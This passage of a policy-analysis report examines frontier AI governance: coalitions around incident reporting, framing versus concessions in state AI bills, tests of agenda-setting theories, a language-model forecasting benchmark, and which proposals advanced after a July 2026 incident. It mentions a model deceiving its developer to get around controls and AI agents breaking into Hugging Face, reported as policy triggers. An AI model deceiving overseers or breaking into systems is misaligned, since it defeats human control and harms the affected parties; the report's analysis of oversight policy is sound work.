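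Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. Some researchers cared mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas thought the two groups could work together on selected policies if they were unlikely to settle their disagreement soon and shared an urgent practical problem.

The proposal assumes that a united community has more influence than several competing ones. Stix and Maas support this with examples from other technologies. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 left a caricature of the field and may have reduced its political influence. These examples make the assumption plausible, but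 a few selected cases cannot show how often unity works.

Unlike the parties to a package deal, everyone here wants the same clause.

Incident reporting could win broad support because many groups can use the same report. Suppose a legislator proposes requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state within a fixed time. Security officials want to learn about stolen models before a foreign government can use them. Researchers worried about losing control of AI want early evidence that a model has deceived its developer. Child-safety groups want a record of harm to young users. Some developers would accept the requirement because it costs less than waiting for a licence and also binds their competitors.

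All four groups can support a requirement that developers report serious incidents to the state, so a legislator doesn't need to decide whether human extinction is likely or whether China is the main threat.

Their agreement becomes harder to maintain when the legislator defines "serious incident". The definition in California's SB 53 shows how much each group in the example would get.

| Supporter | The report it most wants | Does SB 53 require it? |
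|---|---|---|
| Security officials | A thief has copied a model's weights | Only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Researchers worried about loss of control | A model has deceived its developer to get around controls | Yes, if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Child-safety groups | A chatbot has encouraged a child to self-harm | Generally no |
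| Developers willing to accept the duty | A short list of clearly defined events | Largely yes |

A broad first draft can attract all these groups, but the final text can then disappoint some of them. An advocate who wants to keep the coalition together has to settle the definitions early or use another measure to cover what the text leaves out. California took the second approach for some harms to children with SB 243, which will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

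The opposition to federal preemption looks like a real agreement of this type. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative organization, notes that it had repeatedly warned against preemption and reports its survey finding that most Americans wanted to penalize AI companies for harms. State officials wanted to keep their own powers, and AI safety groups wanted to protect the frontier bills pending in the states. They could all oppose the moratorium without writing a common alternative, but agreeing on a new duty is harder because somebody has to draft it.

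Such agreements may also weaken as parties take clearer positions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They describe early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and identify four triggers that could make it partisan. A coalition that never discussed its reasons has little shared basis for staying together once one of those reasons becomes associated with one party.

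### Did the description change, or the measure?

Anyone who credits a framing with a law's success has to rule out the simpler explanation that opponents accepted the law because it required less of them. Reframing changes a proposal's stated purpose but not which companies it covers, what they must do, the deadline or the penalties, whereas a concession changes at least one of those terms.

SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in both framing and substance. Supporters talked more about transparency, and the legislature dropped SB 1047's most demanding duties. These concessions fit Newsom's decisions to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53 better than the new framing does. The later bill still explicitly addresses catastrophic risk throughout, so if he had mainly disliked that framing, he would have had reason to veto SB 53 too.

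New York offers a cleaner comparison because the RAISE Act kept its name and purpose, while Governor Hochul got the bill's duties and penalties reduced in return for signing it.

In 2025 the California legislature passed two chatbot bills presented as protecting children, and Newsom signed only the one with lighter duties. SB 243, which he signed on 13 October, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. On the same day Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He said the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using them.

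Cases where only the name changed are harder to find. The closest is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institute kept testing models with companies' consent, and the new name may have helped it survive under an administration that disliked the old one, but its mission also became narrower.

The way a proposal is framed can have legal effects. The Biden administration could use the Defense Production Act to require compute reporting only because it had a national-security rationale. Without one, it would probably have needed Congress. The framing therefore mattered a good deal, but by giving the president a legal power rather than by changing legislators' minds.

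*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could help analysts detect renaming. The tool scores how much a proposal's text emphasizes each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. An analyst could score two versions of a bill to see whether the emphasis had changed, but would still have to compare the duties separately, because the scores could stay the same even if the fines were reduced.

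A better test would send legislators identical bill text under different descriptions and ask whether they would co-sponsor it. Schiff and Schiff showed that a randomized experiment on thousands of legislative offices is feasible, but they measured engagement rather than support. Until someone measures support in the same way, the state cases are the best evidence, and they suggest that concessions are the main thing that makes proposals acceptable.

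### What an acceptable framing leaves out

Some critics of strategic framing accept that it works but worry about the laws it produces. A drafter who justifies a rule by one danger has a reason to limit the rule to that danger, which would leave other harms uncovered.

SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes enough casualties or damage. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of people one at a time could fall short of that threshold. The White House's 2026 review scheme is also limited because its purpose is cybersecurity, so it doesn't obviously cover a model that manipulates its users or discriminates against job applicants.

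Schiff found the same pattern in the federal documents, where privacy and safety often became routine engineering tasks and human rights received much less attention. He is unsure whether to regret this, because turning a broad ethical aim into a technical practice may remove much of its meaning but may also be the only way an agency can act on it. He suggests that advocates work through risk assessments, standards and reporting rules, which officials already accept and could expand to include wider social concerns.

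Legislators can also address the remaining harms in another law, as California did with companion chatbots. This is reasonable when the first law doesn't prevent a second, but less so when officials believe a narrow law has dealt with AI, or when a federal version preempts the states' broader rules. Stix and Maas warned in 2021 that early framings could become fixed as public perceptions and interests hardened around them.

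A framing is most likely to narrow a proposal when it is also the source of an agency's authority. The Commerce Department could ask about cyberattacks and stolen model weights under the Defense Production Act because both plausibly concerned national defence. It would have had much more trouble justifying questions about biased hiring software, even if many officials thought the answers would be useful.

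## How well agenda-setting models predict adoption

Agenda-setting models have a much better record of explaining adoptions after the fact than of predicting which of several dormant proposals officials will adopt first. With hindsight, analysts can explain Biden's executive order, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 in terms of policy windows, entrepreneurs and concessions. The multiple streams framework has produced hundreds of case studies but few tests, and its main rivals are more informative about how often policy changes than about which proposal officials will adopt.

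### What a prediction would need

In a fair test, the forecaster has to list the proposals in circulation before the policy window opens, including those that look hopeless, and score them all on the same criteria. An analyst who scores them afterwards will tend to let the known outcome influence the scores. Of Kingdon's criteria for survival, "receptive decision-makers" is the most prone to this bias, as the nearly circular score for compute reporting showed.

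The forecaster also needs a rule for turning scores on the four criteria into a ranking, and the framework does not provide one. If outside audits do better than compute reporting on acceptable values but worse on cost, the framework allows either to rank first. A forecaster could rank proposals by how many criteria they pass and break ties by cost. This may be a bad rule, but it could be tested against which proposals are adopted.

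The test must also include policy windows that closed with nothing adopted, as Zahariadis's study of British Rail did. Most case studies cover a single decision, so they cannot show how often a window, a policy entrepreneur and a ready proposal were all present but nothing was adopted.

One correct forecast would be weak evidence that a model works. If officials adopt one of five listed proposals first, a random guess has a one in five chance of being right. The chance of guessing right in three separate windows is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.8 percent, if the outcomes are independent, but in AI governance they often are not. New York and Illinois both followed California, so correct forecasts for all three states would be closer to one good prediction than three.

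### Hundreds of applications, few tests

Literature reviews cited by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg found 645 articles published between 2000 and 2022 that applied the multiple streams framework to evidence, rather than just mentioning it. The count covers only English-language, peer-reviewed articles in one database, so the true number is higher. The vast majority are case studies.

In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) examined 41 articles that they treated as best cases of research using the multiple streams framework. Most came from a list that Zahariadis had compiled to illustrate such research. Only three stated and tested clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones checked this against a larger review of 311 applications, in which 88 percent of the studies were qualitative, 39 studies had clearly stated hypotheses, and about a third discussed all five of the framework's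 main concepts.

Cairney and Jones blame the low "barrier to entry". A researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and write a publishable case study without following a codebook or testing anything. Researchers also adapt the framework, and in five of the 41 articles they changed it so much that their results are hard to compare with anyone else's. The same flexibility has made the framework popular, and Cairney and Jones credit the framework with giving researchers a language they can use in almost any country. Researchers can use that language to describe past decisions even if it doesn't help them predict the next one.

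Michael Howlett (1998) used quantitative data on Canadian federal politics and found that policy windows following routine events, such as elections, were far more common than random ones. Because election dates are usually known in advance, this finding can help forecasters predict when a window will open, but not which proposal will be adopted.

Scott Robinson and Warren Eller (2010) surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools. They found that the same people helped define the problem and develop solutions, and concluded that the two streams were not separate. Supporters of the framework can answer that independent streams are only a conceptual device, but then evidence can't test the assumption. Cairney and Jones thought the propositions in the third study, on the relaunch of the EU's economic agenda, were still broad and often specific to the case.

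Some of the other case studies fit poorly with the criteria of survival. Xufeng Zhu (2008) studied Chinese policy entrepreneurs and found that technical *infeasibility* was an important factor in producing change. Cairney and Jones say this almost contradicts a key part of the framework. A forecaster who ranked Chinese proposals by feasibility could put them in the wrong order, although one study cannot show how often that would happen.

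### The defenders' reply

Zohlnhöfer and Herweg agree that much of this criticism describes older work accurately, but think some of it no longer applies. Researchers now have general hypotheses to test, more consistent definitions of the core concepts and published examples of how to measure them. An author who still tells a story instead of testing a claim therefore "cannot claim that they cannot do better". Zohlnhöfer and Herweg are partly assessing their own work, since they helped develop these tools, but the tools do address the complaint that nobody could tell what the framework ruled out.

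Two papers test parts of the framework quantitatively. DeLeo and Duarte (2022) examined whether indicators drive agenda-setting, which most earlier studies had approached qualitatively, according to Policy & Politics' *Data Matters…Sometimes* (2017). Goyal (2022) studied both the adoption and the non-adoption of an energy conservation code for buildings in India, which meets one of the requirements for a fair test. Neither paper ranks competing proposals before a policy window opens.

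Much of the quantitative work also measures attention, which comes well before adoption. Kristensen, Mortensen and colleagues (2023) assembled 220,000 questions asked by members of parliament in seven countries to study how indicators affect political attention to 17 problems. A dataset that size can include the many times when a problem got worse and few politicians asked about it. But asking a parliamentary question takes a politician very little effort, and a model that predicted questions perfectly might still predict laws poorly.

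Herweg and Engler, in *Of barriers to entry for quantitative multiple streams applications*, identify four difficulties in testing the framework quantitatively. Researchers have to choose a suitable method, specify what causes the change, turn Kingdon's metaphors into falsifiable hypotheses, and find variables that capture them. They discuss three methods. Qualitative comparative analysis looks for combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. Logistic regression estimates how each condition changes the probability of adoption. Event history analysis follows each jurisdiction over time and estimates the chance that it adopts a measure in a given period if it has not already done so. Event history analysis is best suited to studying the order of events, because it uses the date of adoption and the years without it.

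Herweg and Engler consider the difficulties great but not insurmountable. They also insist on separating the causes of agenda change from the causes of policy change. This distinction matters a great deal for AI rules, because senators put licensing on their agenda in 2023 but Congress never voted on it.

The core hypothesis has two problems that better measurement would not solve. First, it holds that agenda change becomes "more likely" when a window is open, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur is pushing, but not by how much, so an increase from 2 to 4 percent would confirm it as well as one from 2 to 40 percent would. Second, it treats each proposal separately. After a serious incident, several proposals may have text, sponsors and advocates at once. The framework then implies that all of them have better prospects, but does not predict which will come first.

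These gaps matter less to someone trying to get a policy adopted than to a forecaster. Signé, for instance, uses the literature to offer policymakers four strategies to choose from, depending on the state of the problem, the policy and the politics. Such advice can be sound even if nobody can estimate how likely it is to work.

### Three rival accounts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Policymakers can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most to specialists, and policy on those issues barely changes for long periods. Occasionally attention surges, outsiders become involved and policy changes abruptly.

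According to Cairney and Jones, Kingdon expected a proposal to need years of softening up, whereas Baumgartner and Jones thought a radical proposal could sometimes skip most of this by moving to a venue less committed to existing policy. A forecaster following Kingdon would therefore favour the familiar, trimmed-down proposal, while one following Baumgartner and Jones would give the radical one a real chance if a new committee or agency took over the issue.

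The theory has stronger quantitative support than the multiple streams framework, but for a different kind of claim. Researchers using a shared codebook and database have found the same basic pattern of budget changes in the United States and seven other countries, and some call it a "general law of public budgets". The pattern describes how often small and very large changes occur, so it does not identify which budget line will jump next year.

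The second rival account is that the status quo has an advantage, because supporters of a new rule have to win at every stage and opponents can usually stop it at any one of them. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 randomly selected issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington, and interviewed more than 300 people. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

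On this account, the best forecast is that officials will adopt nothing. If they do adopt something, one might expect it to be the measure that provokes the least organized opposition, such as a pledge by companies to continue what they already do. This second forecast is an inference from the advantage held by those who block change, not a finding of the study. It also fits poorly with the study's finding that when policy changed at all, it tended to change substantially.

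Todd Makse and Craig Volden (2011) studied whether the attributes of 27 criminal justice policies affected how fast they spread among the US states between 1973 and 2002. Policies spread faster if they were simple, compatible with existing practice and visibly useful. Of the three rivals, this explanation comes closest to giving a ranking, since someone can rate proposals on these attributes before any state adopts them.

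The study is a limited guide to frontier AI, though. It covered policies that at least some states had adopted, so it is better evidence of how quickly a successful idea spreads than of which idea succeeds first. Legislators can also change a proposal's attributes. SB 53 became simpler and more compatible with company practice because its sponsors removed duties to get it passed. A forecaster who rated the final text would be predicting its adoption partly from the bargaining that produced it.

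| Account | What it implies officials will adopt first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | A proposal that is already worked out and has an active entrepreneur when the window opens | Unprepared proposals regularly overtake ready ones |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Possibly a radical proposal, if attention surges and a new venue takes over | Surges of attention produce only small changes |
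| Advantage of the status quo | Nothing, or whatever provokes the least organized opposition | Officials often adopt new rules over well-organized opposition |
| Attributes of proposals | A simple, compatible and visibly useful measure | Complicated measures spread as fast as simple ones |

The accounts overlap more than the table suggests. Cairney and Jones note that the first two can be used together as different ways of interpreting events. At least three of the four would favor a cheap, familiar reporting duty, so seeing officials adopt one first would not distinguish between the theories. It would be more informative if officials first adopted a demanding measure after very little preparation, because that would fit punctuated equilibrium much better than the others.

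### Why predicting failure looks so accurate

Only a few percent of bills introduced in recent US Congresses have become law, and the rate for AI bills is similar. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used official records of 82,967 bills introduced since 2015 and classed 558 as related to AI. Of those, 14 (2.5 percent) had become law. A few more may still pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

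Someone who predicted that every one of the 558 bills would fail would be right 544 times:

accuracy = 544 / 558 = 97.5 percent

This forecast needs no theory and would not help anyone choose between two bills. Researchers can expose the problem with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on bills that passed and the success rate on bills that failed:

balanced accuracy = (0/14 + 544/544) / 2 = 50 percent

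A coin toss would also be expected to score 50 percent.

Because so few bills pass, even a fairly accurate model can also be wrong about most of the bills it predicts will pass. If a model correctly classified 77 percent of the bills that pass and 77 percent of those that fail, it would identify about 11 of the 14 successes among the 558 AI bills. It would also wrongly predict success for about 125 of the failures, so only 8 percent of the roughly 136 bills it predicted would pass would do so. An advocacy group that concentrated on those 136 bills would usefully improve its odds of backing a successful one from 2.5 percent to 8 percent, but it would still be far from knowing which bill will pass.

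A count of bills also understates how often proposals succeed. Congress can copy the text of a failed bill into a larger one, and the original still counts as a failure. An executive order made compute reporting binding without any bill. In the lobbying study, policy changed on about 40 percent of issues, but that rate doesn't apply to individual bills, because several competing bills can address one issue and at most a few will pass. A forecaster has to specify whether the prediction is about a bill, a proposal or any action on the problem.

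### Simulating politicians, voters and companies

Le and colleagues, of Lida Safety and ERA, built GPS-Bench to test how well language models can forecast AI policy and its effects. An appendix describes an earlier system that modeled adoption from public concern and the cost to industry. They have since replaced that system and present its results "not as a current claim", but it is still worth examining as a rare attempt to quantify the chances of particular AI rules being adopted.

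In the earlier system, language models played the parts of politicians, voters, AI companies, security agencies and research labs. Each weighed a proposal by its own interests:

utility = α × re-election + β × party + γ × economy + δ × national security + ε × AI safety

The weight on AI safety, ε, was usually not the largest weight. Each simulated stakeholder reported a position from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for) and how much AI mattered to it at the time. Another model played the government. It weighted these positions by electoral power and returned a probability of adoption.

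Le and colleagues tested the system on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without names or hints about the outcome. It was right on 37 (77 percent), with 95 percent accuracy on cases where the incentives were clear and 66 percent on harder ones. For decisions that were partial or still pending, any probability between 25 and 75 percent counted as correct, so an uncertain forecast could count as a success.

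Adoption was also far more common in this sample than in Congress. Le and colleagues list 28 of the 48 decisions, and 13 of those (about 46 percent) ended in adoption, compared with 2.5 percent of AI bills in Congress. The system's mistakes were concentrated among non-binding international declarations and surprising first adopters. For example, it gave a 35 percent chance that a state without a large AI industry would adopt a pioneering law against AI discrimination, and the state did. Predicting which proposal will be taken up first requires a model that is good at these cases.

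In a second exercise, Le and colleagues compared eleven measures by public concern, which they took from polls, and cost to industry, which they estimated themselves. All three measures that combined high public concern with low cost had passed: rules on election deepfakes, AI voices in robocalls and non-consensual intimate images. Four of the five high-cost measures had failed. Le and colleagues conclude that concern and cost together determine whether an effective rule becomes law.

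The eleven cases cannot support that conclusion, because none of them combined high concern with high cost. A rule that predicts adoption unless cost is high gets nine of the eleven right. Adding a requirement for high concern reduces that to eight. Public concern may well matter, but including it did not improve predictions for these cases. This fits the history of the state bills, where lighter duties explained adoption better than new descriptions did.

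### When is a licence "unadoptable"?

Le and colleagues then multiplied each measure's probability of adoption by a score for how well it would work. A frontier licence scored high for effectiveness, at 0.8, but had a probability of only 0.08, which gave it an expected value of about 0.06 and put it in the category "effective-but-unadoptable". A ban on AI voices in robocalls had the same effectiveness score and a probability of 0.82, so its expected value was 0.66. Voluntary commitments by companies were very likely to be adopted, at 0.85, but scored only 0.2 for effectiveness, so their expected value was 0.17.

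Only half of that label comes from the simulation. Le and colleagues assigned the other half, the effectiveness score, themselves, based on whether a measure supplies the control missing in a particular type of policy failure. No country has had the licence in place long enough to check its score. The simulated half depends heavily on circumstances, as their scenarios for a licence and a reporting duty show.

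| Simulated situation | Frontier training licence | Compute reporting |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 8% | 18% |
| Just after an attack on an electricity grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment blamed on AI | 72% | 72% |
| Shrinking economy, with AI a source of growth | 8% | 72% |
| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

In this model, a licence is unadoptable only while few people are worried or when it threatens growth. After an attack, its chances rise tenfold. The licence and the lighter reporting duty have the same probability of adoption after an incident, which is when advocates most want to know which is more likely. Before an election, the reporting duty is clearly more likely to be adopted. A country can have both an incident and an election within a few months, as the United States did in 2026, so a forecaster would have to choose the scenario beforehand to avoid picking whichever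 one fits the outcome.

Le and colleagues describe these figures as scenario estimates and ask readers to focus on the ordering and the shifts rather than the exact values. Even so, an 82 percent chance of licensing after a single attack looks high compared with Congress's record. The estimate may be high because the language model's training data contains far more accounts of disasters that led to new laws than of disasters that did not, but the study did not test this explanation.

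### Did the model already know the outcomes?

A language model trained on text written after a decision may remember the outcome instead of predicting it. Removing names only partly prevents this. For example, one case in the backtest was a bill on safety tests and liability in a state that is an AI hub, and anyone who had followed SB 1047 would recognize it.

To check the results, Le and colleagues had another model reword the 48 descriptions, and accuracy stayed between 73 and 81 percent. They tested the system on eight invented jurisdictions and measures, which had no real outcomes for it to remember, and it got all eight right. They also reversed the incentives in five real cases. When they placed the vetoed frontier bill one week after a catastrophic AI attack, its predicted chance of adoption rose to 82 percent. When they described compliance as costly and the public as unaware of election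 deepfakes, the predicted chance of a ban that had actually passed fell to 30 percent.

These checks are good evidence that the system responds to incentives and does not only repeat memorized outcomes, but much weaker evidence that it responds correctly. Nobody knows what a legislature would have done in the reversed cases. Le and colleagues set the right answers when they constructed the invented cases, so a perfect score means that the language model's answers matched their view of how politics works.

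The benchmark that replaced this system includes a more direct audit, in which Le and colleagues asked models about six outcomes from 2023 or later. A version of GPT-3.5 with a stated training cutoff of September 2021 answered four correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six correctly. A small model answered only one correctly but reproduced many later events when asked differently. A model may therefore contain information about the outcomes even if its stated cutoff predates them or it does poorly on a few direct questions.

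The newer benchmark also compares forecasts of adoption with simple rules. A rule that uses only the jurisdiction reaches a balanced accuracy of 86 percent, while a language model given a description of the bill reaches 80 percent. The rule does well because the collection mixes places where most recorded measures passed with the US Congress, where most failed. It could not rank two bills before the same Congress. In a separate test on 329 US bills, models given only the title scored between 51 and 55 percent, barely better than guessing.

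Adding a dated list of events that preceded the bill raised the language model's score from 80 to 89 percent. This modestly supports the idea of policy windows, because such a list contains information about timing and political pressure that the bill's text lacks. But the higher score is only three points above the jurisdiction rule's, and the lists may favour measures that passed. In an earlier version of one test, a failed bill dropped out of the sample because there was no published analysis of it to take the events from.

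It is hard to build a test whose outcomes a model could not have seen in training. Le and colleagues need measures that officials decided on after the model's training ended. Adoptions are visible immediately, but a bill in Congress officially fails only when the session ends, up to two years later. The recent cases that met their conditions included 18 adoptions and one failure. Always predicting adoption would be right for 95 percent of that sample, just as always predicting failure would be right for most bills in Congress.

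They have instead stored 68 dated predictions about measures that are still pending, and plan to score them after Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. Most of the measures will probably fail, so the useful test will be whether the few that pass received higher probabilities than the rest.

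## Which proposals were taken up first after the incidents of July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, at least eight proposals for governing advanced AI were already public. By December, outside audits had come closest to binding law, through two California acts that regulate auditors but do not require any company to hire one. Companies and governments had also made voluntary commitments on audits, on evaluators working inside AI companies and on an international channel for incidents. Congress had passed nothing on frontier models. Incident reporting, which looked like the strongest proposal in June, had led only to new bills.

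Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July, falls outside this comparison because the legislature had already passed it in May.

### Scoring the proposals as of June

The scores below run from 0 to 2. In each of the first four columns, a proposal scores 2 if it passed one of Kingdon's criteria of survival, 1 if the evidence was mixed and 0 if it failed. "Public cost" covers only government spending. The cost to industry has its own column, where 2 means a low cost. In the last column, a proposal scores 2 if at least one legislative chamber had passed a bill containing it, 1 if a bill or published draft contained part of it and 0 if no such bill is known.

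The evidence dates from before July, but the scores date from December, when the outcomes were known. Hindsight may have influenced the scores, especially those for receptive officials.

| Proposal | Feasibility | Values | Public cost | Receptive officials | Total of the four | Cost to industry | Bill under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
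| Outside audits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluators inside companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown duty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Power to halt a model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Industry-wide pause | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| International incident channel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | None needed |

The main reasons for the scores are these:

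- Incident reporting: California had required it since January, and legislators in New York and Illinois had voted for it too. Semafor also listed it among the main parts of a federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June.
- Outside audits: OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audit duty in Illinois. But four California bills had lost their audit requirements along the way, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. Trade associations had complained that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". A state agency expected a register of auditors alone to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).
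- Evaluators inside companies: the June draft gave licensed auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems. Anthropic's policy framework of the same month asked for evaluators who could examine a company's most capable models and question its staff. Neither document would have stationed evaluators there permanently.
- Shutdown duty: a company can switch off a model on its own servers at little public expense, but it cannot recall published weights. Governor Newsom had vetoed the California bill with this duty, and the later state laws left it out.
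- Power to halt a model: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". An export-control letter had just led his own company to withdraw two models. Descriptions of the June draft mention fines but no power to suspend a model.
- Licensing: nobody had agreed what a model must do to pass. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which only asked for a plan on licensing, had not moved since September 2025.
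- Industry-wide pause: the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in an open letter in 2023, and no government had ordered one.
- International incident channel: it costs little, and a president can agree to one without a bill. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That is thin evidence of interest in a channel, so this row is the least certain.

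### The order each model implies

A forecaster still needs a rule for turning these scores into a ranking. For the multiple streams framework, the simplest rule is to add the four survival scores and break ties by cost to industry. Audits, for example, get 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the advantage of the status quo decides the outcome, only cost to industry matters. For the account based on a proposal's attributes, feasibility can stand in for simplicity, and low cost to industry can stand in for compatibility with what companies already do.

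The EU's rules for general-purpose models suggest one more rule, which is to bet on whatever is already in a moving bill.

| Account | Binding measures | Voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Incident reporting; audits; evaluators inside companies and shutdown duty (tied); power to halt; pause; licensing | Incident reporting; international channel; audits; evaluators inside companies and shutdown ability (tied); pause |
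| Advantage of the status quo | Nothing. Failing that, incident reporting; then audits, evaluators and shutdown duty (tied); then the rest (tied) | Incident reporting and international channel (tied); audits, evaluators and shutdown ability (tied); pause |
| Attributes of proposals | Incident reporting; audits, evaluators and shutdown duty (tied); power to halt and pause (tied); licensing | Incident reporting and international channel (tied); audits, evaluators and shutdown ability (tied); pause |
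| Punctuated equilibrium | Possibly a demanding measure such as a pause, if a new venue takes over the issue; no further order | No clear order |
| Bill under way | Incident reporting and audits (tied); evaluators and licensing (tied); then the rest (tied) | Does not apply |

Licensing and a power to halt models have no voluntary version, so they appear only among the binding measures. The channel appears only among the voluntary measures because it is a promise between governments, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

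### What happened between July and December

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it requires or would require | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors for frontier developers; Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency | Dormant; its Democratic author is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Developers would keep the ability to shut their systems down; Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Dormant |
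| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Dormant |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September | A state agency must set up a system for designating expert auditors | Enacted, binding; main duties not yet due |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law must register | Enacted, binding; main duties not yet due |
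| Pledges on embedded evaluators | From 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI would let outside evaluators work inside the company | Adopted, voluntary |
| US–China incident channel | Announced 25 September | The two governments would communicate about AI incidents | Adopted, voluntary |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | Six companies would use internal controls and outside auditors | Adopted, voluntary |
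| Anthropic's draft bill | October | Registered evaluators, incident reports and a court-ordered halt | Dormant; a private draft |

Crowell & Moring date the FRONTIER Act to June, but only the longer discussion draft existed then. They also write that the sponsors introduced the superintelligence ban in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* described the ban in mid-September as announced but not yet introduced. Both accounts are right if the sponsors introduced it later that month.

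### California regulates the auditors

SB 813 would probably have passed even without the July incidents. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, and the organization Fathom sponsored it. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the state Senate passed it 31 to 7 on 27 January 2026, more than five months before the attack. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it on 1 July. The final votes came on 30 August, one day before the legislature's deadline for passing bills.

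Its companion, AB 1405, passed the Assembly by 62 votes to 4 in June 2025, but the Senate's appropriations committee held it that August, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1405* (2025). On 28 July 2026, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025) still showed no action since then. The plan to revive the bill also came before the attack, although the incidents could have helped to free it. Before the July hearing, McNerney and the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had announced that they would pass the two bills together, and SB 813 at that stage could take effect only if AB 1405 became law.

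Seven senators opposed SB 813 in January and none did in August, but the bill changed between the votes, which makes the shift hard to interpret. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the versions. In the original, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have been presumed careful if sued over an injury. Later drafts dropped that protection and created a seven-member state commission on AI standards. The state chamber of commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final law drops the commission and gives its work to an existing agency.

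Assembly committee votes show little sign that support for the bill surged after the attack. The privacy committee backed it 11–2 on 1 July, and the appropriations committee 11–3 on 13 August.

The incidents are more likely to have affected what Newsom did. He signed SB 813 the day after it reached his desk. Nine days later he issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines in both laws forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify, though neither law included these proposals. McNerney also used the new mood, saying on the day of the signing that "just this week" people had learned of real threats to humanity from powerful AI (*Newsom Signs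 McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office).

Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a developer to have an audit, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job with a company while auditing it, and they must keep their reports for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The responsible state agency has until January 2028 to decide how it will choose these organizations.

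This sequence makes sense given how earlier audit requirements failed. Trade associations had argued that companies could not be made to hire auditors when the auditors had no standards, credentials or professional discipline. The Assembly committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle, more than any lack of interest in audits, so legislators created the profession first. If a later bill requires audits, opponents will find it harder to say that nobody is qualified to do them.

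The industry was divided. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 in 2025 and both bills in 2026, warning that California would have a separate regime while international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

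### Three promises in September

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. On-site evaluators can see how a company behaves between formal reviews, but under a pledge the company decides what access to give and when to withdraw it.

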